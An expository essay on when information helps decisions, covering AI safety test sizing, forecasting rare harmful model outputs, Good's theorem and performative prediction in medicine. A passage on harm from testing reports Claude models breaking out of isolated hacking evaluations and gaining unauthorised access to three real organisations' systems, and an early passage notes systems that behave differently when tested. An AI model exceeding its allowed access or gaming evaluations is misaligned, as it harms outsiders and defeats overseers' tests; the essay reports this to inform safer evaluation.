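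Measuring $q_1$ requires a reference system that is known to be unsafe, and the result carries over only if the new system responds to the procedure in the same way. That may not be true of systems that behave differently when tested. Measuring $q_0$ is harder, because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable. A campaign also costs far more than a prompt, so the relevant comparison is evidence per dollar. Still, at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same campaign would replace about 44,000 prompts, and the money for that many prompts could pay for many experts.

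### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

A test also has to account for how often people will use the system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous tasks with several steps. In its example, an AI agent fails ten attempts at each of a task's four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make 169 attempts in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only 10, because it then needs just four successes in any of its attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in use than it was in the test, and the test doesn't check this.

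In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its chance of causing a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model's replies vary, so a query that it answers safely once may get a harmful reply one time in a million. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they measure how the highest probabilities change as the number of queries grows.

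They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that, for large $n$ and under fairly general conditions,

$$-\log n = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$, so each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

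Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Overestimates are better than underestimates for a developer that loses much more from an unsafe release than from a delay.

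The method gets around Kaur's limits by replacing many of the missing trials with an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which can be checked only roughly against the ten riskiest test queries. It also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which would be false if attackers adapted to the system. In the experiments, deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test. The researchers think the forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but nobody can easily check that.

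Estimating a tiny elicitation probability can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to reduce the number. The tester alters the model to make harmful outputs more likely, samples from the altered version, and gives less weight to outputs that the original model would have been less likely to produce than the altered one.

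Both methods need a harm to look for, but a developer may also worry about kinds of failure that it hasn't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will include a kind of failure not yet seen. Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, it remains valid if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. Even then, the developer knows only that new kinds of failure are fairly uncommon, and one of them could be much worse than anything seen in the test.

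### Choosing the size of a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, before building an evaluation, developers specify which decision depends on it and what result would count as dangerous. Once they have done that, they can use the expected value of sample information (EVSI) to choose the evaluation's size, instead of a conventional level of confidence.

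Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, do this for medical risk models. A hospital system with a model from elsewhere can use it to decide whom to treat, treat everyone or treat no one, and it can first check the model on a sample of its own patients. To find the value of a sample of size $N$, an analyst simulates the whole process many times:

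1. Draw a possible truth about the model's accuracy and the base rate from current beliefs.
2. Simulate a study of $N$ patients in which that is the truth.
3. Update the beliefs and choose the option that now looks best.
4. Record how well that option does under the truth from step 1.

The average result, minus the expected result of the best choice without the study, is the EVSI.

They applied this to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, starting with data on 500 American patients. They measured value as net benefit, in units of correctly treated patients. For doctors who would treat at a 2% risk, a study of 1,000 more patients captured about 80% of the value of perfect information. Across the 800,000 or so heart attacks in the United States each year, that gain would be equivalent to correctly identifying 806 more patients who would die. Going beyond 4,000 patients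 added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the data from the first 500 patients had already settled the choice, so a further study of any size would have added no value.

The same reasoning gives the best number of trials in the release example. The next table again uses harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 and a 10% prior, with payoffs in millions of dollars. The assumed cost of each trial is \$100, including the expert's time to check the output.

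| Trials | Release if failures are at most | EVSI | Net of testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | Never release | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2.40 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4.26 | 3.26 |
| 20,000 | 13 | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| 30,000 | 20 | 7.55 | 4.55 |
| 40,000 | 27 | 8.14 | 4.14 |

The best of these sizes is 30,000. Running only the first few hundred trials would be a waste, because no result from them could change the decision. A developer that can run only 520 should therefore run none, or look for a procedure that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found diminishing returns from the start because their doctors' decision was already close, whereas this developer would need substantial evidence to change its mind.

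### Harm done by testing

A decision about whether to run a test should take into account any harm the test does. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) defines the utility of an evaluation as the value of the information it provides minus its expected ethical harm and expected material cost. One of the paper's examples is Tesla's testing of self-driving cars on public roads in California, which drew criticism after crashes.

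Tests of AI systems that run entirely on computers can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to stay in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration let them out, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). The earliest incident was in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic therefore also lost the information that the suspended tests would have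 provided.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose the trials in the release example carried the same risk and each affected run did \$1 million of damage. A test with 30,000 trials would then do an expected \$1.3 million of harm, and the best test size in the table would fall to 20,000. Hacking tests are riskier than most, and all six runs came from three incidents, so the risk depends much more on how the developer sets up its tests than on how many it runs. Checking that the test environment is sealed may be more worthwhile than running fewer trials.

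Much of this harm falls on people who have no say in the test. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses may run a test even when the expected harm to others exceeds the test's value to the developer.

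## When free information helps and when it can hurt

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker should run a test before choosing if it costs nothing and harms nobody. Free information can hurt when one of those conditions fails. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, dates Ramsey's note to the 1920s.

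### Good's theorem

Let $a^*$ be the best action for someone who has to choose without the signal. Someone who sees the signal first can still choose $a^*$, so for every result $z$:

$$\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid z)\,u(a,\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid z)\,u(a^*,\theta)$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(z)$ and summing over all results turns the left side into the expected payoff of choosing after the signal. The right side becomes the expected payoff of $a^*$ under the prior, because the posteriors average out to the prior. Seeing the signal first is therefore at least as good on average as choosing without it, and better if at least one possible result would make some other action better than $a^*$.

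The proof relies on four conditions:

1. The decision-maker maximises expected payoff, both before and after seeing the signal.
2. The decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and knows this beforehand. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.
3. The state doesn't depend on what the decision-maker chooses or on whether they look. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
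4. The signal doesn't change the payoffs or the available actions, and nobody else reacts to it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after finding out who the villain is.

Later sections cover forecasts that change outcomes and tested parties that respond to the test.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to observations that make something more probable without making it certain. Skyrms showed more generally that the theorem holds as long as people trust their future beliefs. For example, if they knew that they would later put the chance of danger at 30%, they would put it at 30% now.

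The release example shows why this is enough. As the probability of danger rises from 0 to 4.76%, the developer's best payoff falls in a straight line from 10 to 0, then stays at 0. Because the graph bends only upwards, a test that spreads the probability around the same average can't lower the average payoff. Ulysses, by contrast, expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe. He didn't trust that future belief, so he was right to make sure he couldn't act on it.

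In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow question whether ordinary observation meets the second condition. They imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position, so if it is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays \$1 if it wins. Before looking, they would buy neither, because odd and even are equally likely. If they look when the hand is at 53, they bet on even, because two of the three possible positions are even, and they lose. The same happens at every position, because the positions on either side of an odd one are even, and vice versa.

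One objection is that someone who knew exactly which three positions remained could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is. Even if they are right, a test that returns "pass" or "flag" avoids this problem because the user knows which result came back.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the person would take both.

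Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the action. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000, or \$990,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or \$11,000, so they take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists count only what an action causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more either way, so they take both.

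Now suppose the person can look into the closed box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. After looking, even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes. If she saw the million, she would get \$1,001,000 instead of \$1,000,000, and if she saw an empty box, \$1,000 instead of nothing. She therefore expects \$11,000 if she looks and \$990,000 if she takes the closed box unseen, so she would pay up to \$979,000 not to look.

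A causal decision theorist is indifferent between looking in the closed box and not looking, because she will take both boxes either way. If she thinks the closed box is full with probability $q$, she expects to get $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000q$ whether or not she plans to look.

The proof fails for the evidential decision theorist because it uses the same $P(z)$ for both plans. In her view, the chance that the box is full is 1% if she looks and 99% if she takes only the closed box without looking. She wouldn't mind looking if she could commit to taking only the closed box afterwards.

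### The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, regards this as a defect in evidential decision theory. He argues that someone should surely take the advice of a friend who has the same beliefs and values but more information, even if the friend can pass on only the advice. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had seen inside the closed box would recommend taking both boxes whatever was in it. Arntzenius argues that people should likewise follow the advice of their better-informed future selves, which evidential decision theorists fail to do.

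A common defence of taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz compares this to arguing that people should fly first class because everyone who does is rich.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also reject evidential decision theory, but they don't think its worst failing is that it can recommend paying to avoid information. That payment at least stops the agent from later making a choice that looks bad now. They describe a prisoner whose captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red for torture or green for no torture, and it is right 90% of the time. Each time he sees red, he can pay \$1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he knows that he will make the same choice whenever he sees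 red.

A red light means a 90% chance of torture if his policy is not to pay, but a chance between 50% and 90% if his policy is to pay, because the light he sees may then be rigged. An evidential decision theorist would pay, although paying can't affect the coin and no later decision depends on the light. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this argument depends on a disputed assumption about how people should update their beliefs when they may have lost their memory.

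Causal decision theorists may have to avoid free information too. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for them as long as the information is free and is only about the state. But looking can itself be evidence. In an example from Schwarz, a person chooses between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor put \$1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, and \$2 in the white box if she didn't, leaving the other box empty in each case. The person thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

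Without looking, the person takes the white box, which has an expected value of \$1. Looking would convince them that the predictor had expected them to look, so they would take the black box, which they now value at 50 cents. Looking doesn't move the money, but it leads to a choice they currently think is worse.

In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) found that this can happen when people know they will follow causal decision theory later, but never when they can control their future choices. Here, someone who could commit to the white box could look out of the window and still expect \$1. These problems don't arise in the release example as long as a developer's decision to run the test is not itself evidence about whether the system is safe.

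### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

The first condition fails for people who don't maximise expected payoff under a single probability. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) considers people who have too little evidence to settle on one probability. They may instead use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected payoff over that range.

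Suppose such a person can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.5. She has almost no idea whether a certain company will go bankrupt, and puts the chance anywhere from 10% to 90%. An informant who knows both answers offers to tell her only whether "heads" and "bankrupt" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, heads is as likely as bankruptcy, and if they don't, it is as likely as survival. Either way, her probability of heads goes from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. The bet's worst expected payoff is now 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2, or −1.5, so she turns it down. She would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to hear from the informant.

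Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, accept that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise probabilities. They respond by favoring decision rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to. Under a permissive rule, the person above could still take the bet after hearing from the informant.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering*, considers people who care about risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow. In her theory, a person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$, this gives

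$$u_1 + r(p_2+p_3)\,(u_2-u_1) + r(p_3)\,(u_3-u_2)$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the problem with a choice from the Allais paradox, a case where most people's preferences conflict with expected utility. The payoff depends on a number drawn from 1 to 100.

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
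|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Risky option | 0 | \$5 million | \$1 million |

Suppose the cautious person's utilities for nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million are 0, 1 and 2. She values the safe option at 1 and the risky one at 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.990, so she prefers the safe one. Someone then offers to tell her whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of \$5 million, which she values at 1.65, so she would take it. Accepting the information therefore has the same effect as choosing the risky option at the start, so she would rather not know.

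Critics object that a bookmaker could charge her to withhold otherwise free information, and that rational preferences shouldn't allow this. In Buchak's defence, evidence can mislead as well as help, and someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably decline that risk. The decision-maker in this example would pay very little to avoid the information, because the two options are so close in value. She could also listen safely if she could commit to the safe option first.

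### When other people react

A person who receives information privately can at least try to ignore it. If other people receive it too, ignoring it doesn't protect that person, because the others' reactions can change the options available.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, showed that public information can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose two growers each have a crop worth 100, and hail will ruin one of the crops, with an equal chance of either. If the growers agree in advance to share whatever survives, each gets 50. But if a perfect public forecast shows whose crop will be ruined before they sign, the other grower has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each grower therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. The average is still 50, but if each grower's utility is the square root of money,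 the gamble is worth only 25 to each, and each would pay up to 25 to prevent the forecast.

The forecast would do no harm if it came after they had signed, and it could help if it let the victim save the crop. Hirshleifer was concerned with information that only moves wealth from one person to another. A trader who gets such information early can profit even though it adds nothing to what the economy produces, so individuals may spend too much on forecasting.

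Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found a different way for a public signal to do harm. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the true state but also wants to match what everyone else does, as traders might. Each has a private signal with precision $\beta$ and sees a public one with precision $\alpha$. The weight on matching others is $r$. In equilibrium, people give the public signal a weight of

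$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

The weight that would minimise their error is only $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. People rely on the public signal too much because it also helps them predict each other. Gains from matching others cancel out across the population, so only the errors about the state matter for total welfare. The average squared error is

$$\frac{\alpha + (1-r)^2\beta}{[\alpha + (1-r)\beta]^2}$$

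Suppose that $r$ is 0.75 and $\beta$ is 1. Without a public signal, the error is 1. Adding one with a precision of 0.125 raises the error to 1.33, because people give the signal a weight of a third instead of a ninth. At a precision of 0.5, the error is 1 again, and at a precision of 1 it is 0.68. In this case, a public forecast reduces the error only if its precision is above 0.5.

Svensson (2006) argued that the model mostly supports publishing information. Making a public signal slightly more precise can do harm only if $r$ is above one half and private signals are at least eight times as precise as the public one. A weather service or central bank often has information that is more than one-eighth as precise as its users' own, so making its public signal slightly more precise would usually do no harm.

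In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) apply similar reasoning to teams competing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its system won't cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose there are two teams, each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. The equilibrium risks of disaster are then as follows.

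| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains too little from cutting safety to make up for the extra risk. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. With a lead of 1 or more, it is fully safe.

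The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk is 67% whether teams know only their own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that secretly learned its rival's capability would still benefit, as Good's theorem implies, because the rival couldn't react. The danger arises when both teams know each other's capabilities and each expects the other to respond.

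### Advice that discourages checking

Free advice can also make a decision worse by reducing the incentive to check further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much more evidence to pay for. In one example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient whose condition could be mild, severe or one that treatment makes worse. Not treating has a payoff of 0. The doctor can buy diagnostic evidence, which costs more the more uncertainty it removes. The AI system tells the doctor, without error, whether the condition is severe.

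| Condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treating | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Made worse by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, the doctor buys evidence costing 0.244 per patient and makes decisions worth 0.364. With advice, the doctor treats the severe cases and stops checking the rest, because further evidence is no longer worth its cost. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because mild cases go untreated. But the doctor saves the whole cost of checking, so the payoff after costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

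This is compatible with Good's theorem, which concerns the decision-maker's whole payoff, including the effort of gathering any further evidence. The doctor is better off with the advice, but patients may not be, because they benefit from good decisions and not from the effort the doctor saves. A hospital that judged the system by its doctors' satisfaction could therefore miss any harm to patients.

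The advice can't make the doctor worse off here because the model measures the cost of evidence by the average amount of uncertainty it removes, in bits or a similar unit. Under that measure, running the same checks after the advice never costs more on average than running them without it, so the doctor can always stick to the original plan. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a quadratic measure of cost, in which advice lowers the value of decisions by 22.5% and the payoff after costs by 21.1%. Although the advice is free, the original checks would cost an average of 0.66 after it, compared with 0.48 without it, so the theorem's fourth condition fails.

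Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower decision quality in their model when there are only two states. In the release example, the system is either safe or unsafe, so advice wouldn't make the decision worse, even if the developer responded by checking less. With three or more states, advice can answer one question and remove the incentive to investigate another.

More informative advice doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, decisions are worth 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with coarse advice and 5.72 with advice that reveals the state. Each step is more informative in Blackwell's sense, but the first makes decisions worse. These results are theoretical and don't show how often real advice has this effect. To find out, Chen and colleagues recommend recording how advice changes follow-up tests and verification as well as final choices.

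## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. A frost forecast doesn't change the weather, so a weather service can check it by waiting to see whether frost comes. But if a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road may become congested. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, usually because people act on it. They give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

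The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling, but a forecast can also be self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the event it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to the prediction with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

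Good's theorem requires that the state not depend on what the decision-maker does, and both kinds of forecast violate this condition. Valuing such a forecast requires comparing what happens when people see it with what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Coming true, scoring well and doing good

Let $f(p)$ be the probability that the event happens if the forecaster announces a probability of $p$. For frost, $f$ is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. When a forecast does affect the outcome, it is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is still correct after people have responded to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that at least one such forecast exists if $f$ has no jumps.

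Suppose that the chance of default is 52.5% plus a quarter of whatever probability the bank announces (these numbers fit a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues). A forecast of 70% is self-consistent, because 52.5% plus a quarter of 70% is 70%. Its expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the chance of default to 72.5% and gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.205. It is further from the actual chance of default, but it improves the score by more than that error worsens it, because it makes the outcome more predictable. Borrowers would do best if the bank announced 0%, since only 52.5% of them would then default.

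Perdomo and colleagues define the first two of these standards for any predictive model. Let $\theta$ be the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell$ the loss from its errors. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it leads to, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its own influence is included:

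$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In the default example, a forecast of 70% is stable and one of 80% is optimal. "Optimal" means only that the forecast minimizes prediction error, unless the loss also measures how well people fare.

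Organisations often respond to falling accuracy by retraining a model on recent data. A bank that starts with a forecast of 52.5% and keeps replacing it with the latest default rate would announce 65.6%, then 68.9%, and eventually settle at 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the optimal one.

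A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest loss on the data that results from its own use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model leads to can't refute it, which makes the model hard to criticise from its record.

### A wrong forecast that prevents three events in four

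Suppose that 40% of people get a disease without treatment and 10% get it with treatment, and that people receive treatment when the forecast is above 25%.

| Forecast | Response | Cases per 100 people | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No treatment | 40 | 0.33 |
| 40% | Treatment | 10 | 0.18 |

No forecast can come true, because a forecast of 25% or less leads to a rate of 40% and a higher forecast leads to a rate of 10%. A forecaster who always announced the latest rate would alternate between 10% and 40%, and people would get treatment only every other time.

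The forecast of 40% is four times the actual rate, but acting on it prevents 30 of the 40 cases that would occur without treatment. If people would otherwise have gone untreated, the forecast's value is those 30 prevented cases, before subtracting the cost of treatment. Someone who checked only its accuracy might withdraw it, and the 30 cases would no longer be prevented. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that models that prompt the most successful treatments may look the least accurate afterwards, and that doctors may stop trusting them.

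A self-consistent forecast exists if people respond more gradually. Suppose that nobody gets treated at a forecast of 15%, everybody does at 35%, and the share rises steadily in between. A forecast of 25% then leads half of the people to get treated, and 25% of the whole group falls ill, as forecast. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, but it would lead everybody to get treated, and only 10% would fall ill, which is 15 fewer cases per 100 people.

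People may stop responding to a forecast of 40% if they notice that only 10% fall ill. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) report two opposing views that Khosrowi describes. One holds that the influence of predictions can be good, while the other holds that forecasters should model people's responses and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second may give up the benefits of that influence. A forecaster can avoid the dilemma here by announcing a 40% risk *without treatment*, which is true and gives people the same reason to act.

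### An accurate forecast that costs lives

Suppose 95% of patients with some illness die without treatment and 50% die with it. Doctors withhold treatment when the forecast risk of death is above 90%, because they think treatment would be futile.

| Forecast | Response | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Withhold treatment | 95 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | Treat | 50 | 0.25 |

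Both forecasts come true. The 95% forecast has a much better Brier score but leads to 45 more deaths per 100 patients, so a hospital that chose between the two by score would choose the one that leads to more deaths. A calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is lower, and so better, when the outcome is more certain, and withholding treatment makes death more certain.

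The doctors' rule wrongly assumes that high-risk patients can't benefit from treatment, so this case doesn't show that doctors are better off uninformed. Doctors who knew both death rates would treat everyone, whatever the forecast.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their illustration, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. ECMO might have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would have no recent transplant patients on ECMO to learn from.

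Some of these patients might have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Both kinds would appear in the hospital's records as correct predictions of death, so the records can't show how many deaths the rule has caused.

### Checking a model after deployment

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when the usual checks would miss this kind of harm. In their set-up, a model divides patients into two groups that doctors previously treated alike, either treating everyone or treating no one. Doctors then start treating only the group for which the model predicts a higher probability of the outcome, which may be good (such as survival) or bad (such as a heart attack).

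One of the most common checks is the AUC, which measures how well a model distinguishes patients who had the outcome from those who did not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the first group received a higher forecast than one from the second, with ties counting as half. A model that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest, and these are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind (the numbers here are invented).

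| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, treating everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After, treating only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and that doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model beneficial and self-defeating, and warn that a hospital might withdraw it for poor performance.

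In this set-up, only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that group's results move further from the other group's and falls if they move closer. A rise can be good or bad for patients, depending on what the model predicts and what doctors did before.

| Whom doctors now treat | What they did before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
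| Patients likely to do well | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. The table applies only when the old practice was the same for everyone, the model uses a single yes/no feature, and the mix of patients doesn't change. The researchers recommend the table for working out whether a model has already done harm, not for routinely evaluating new ones.

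They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to the outcome it predicts. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment doesn't affect that outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but this is too strong if treatment has other drawbacks. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours, which in this example don't respond to it, the forecasts would have stayed calibrated and the patients would have avoided the side effects.

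In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model, it would correctly predict 30%, and the check would no longer reveal a problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI software seems to focus mostly on predictive performance. They want it to focus instead on changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

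### Forecasting the outcome under each action

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by giving a separate forecast for each action. In the example with 95% and 50% death rates, a doctor who sees both numbers knows that treatment saves 45 patients in 100. Neither number depends on what the doctor decides. If treatment is scarce, the doctor can give it to the patients whose two forecasts differ most, instead of those with the highest or lowest risk.

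Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study cases in which a prediction about a person affects that person's outcome. They show that a single efficient predictor can encode the best decision rule for many competing objectives. It can therefore help users choose the decision that leads to the result they want, unlike a predictor trained only to be accurate.

Learning what each action does is difficult. Balcarcel and colleagues explain that models of this kind ideally need data from randomised trials. Ordinary records can be enough only if they include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, which they may not. For example, doctors may treat the patients who look strongest, which makes a treatment seem better than it is. Each patient also receives only one of the actions, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other.

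Forecasts for each action may also miss some effects of the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a bank could forecast default separately for each interest rate, but customers might still change their finances to get a better score.

### Withholding the forecast at random

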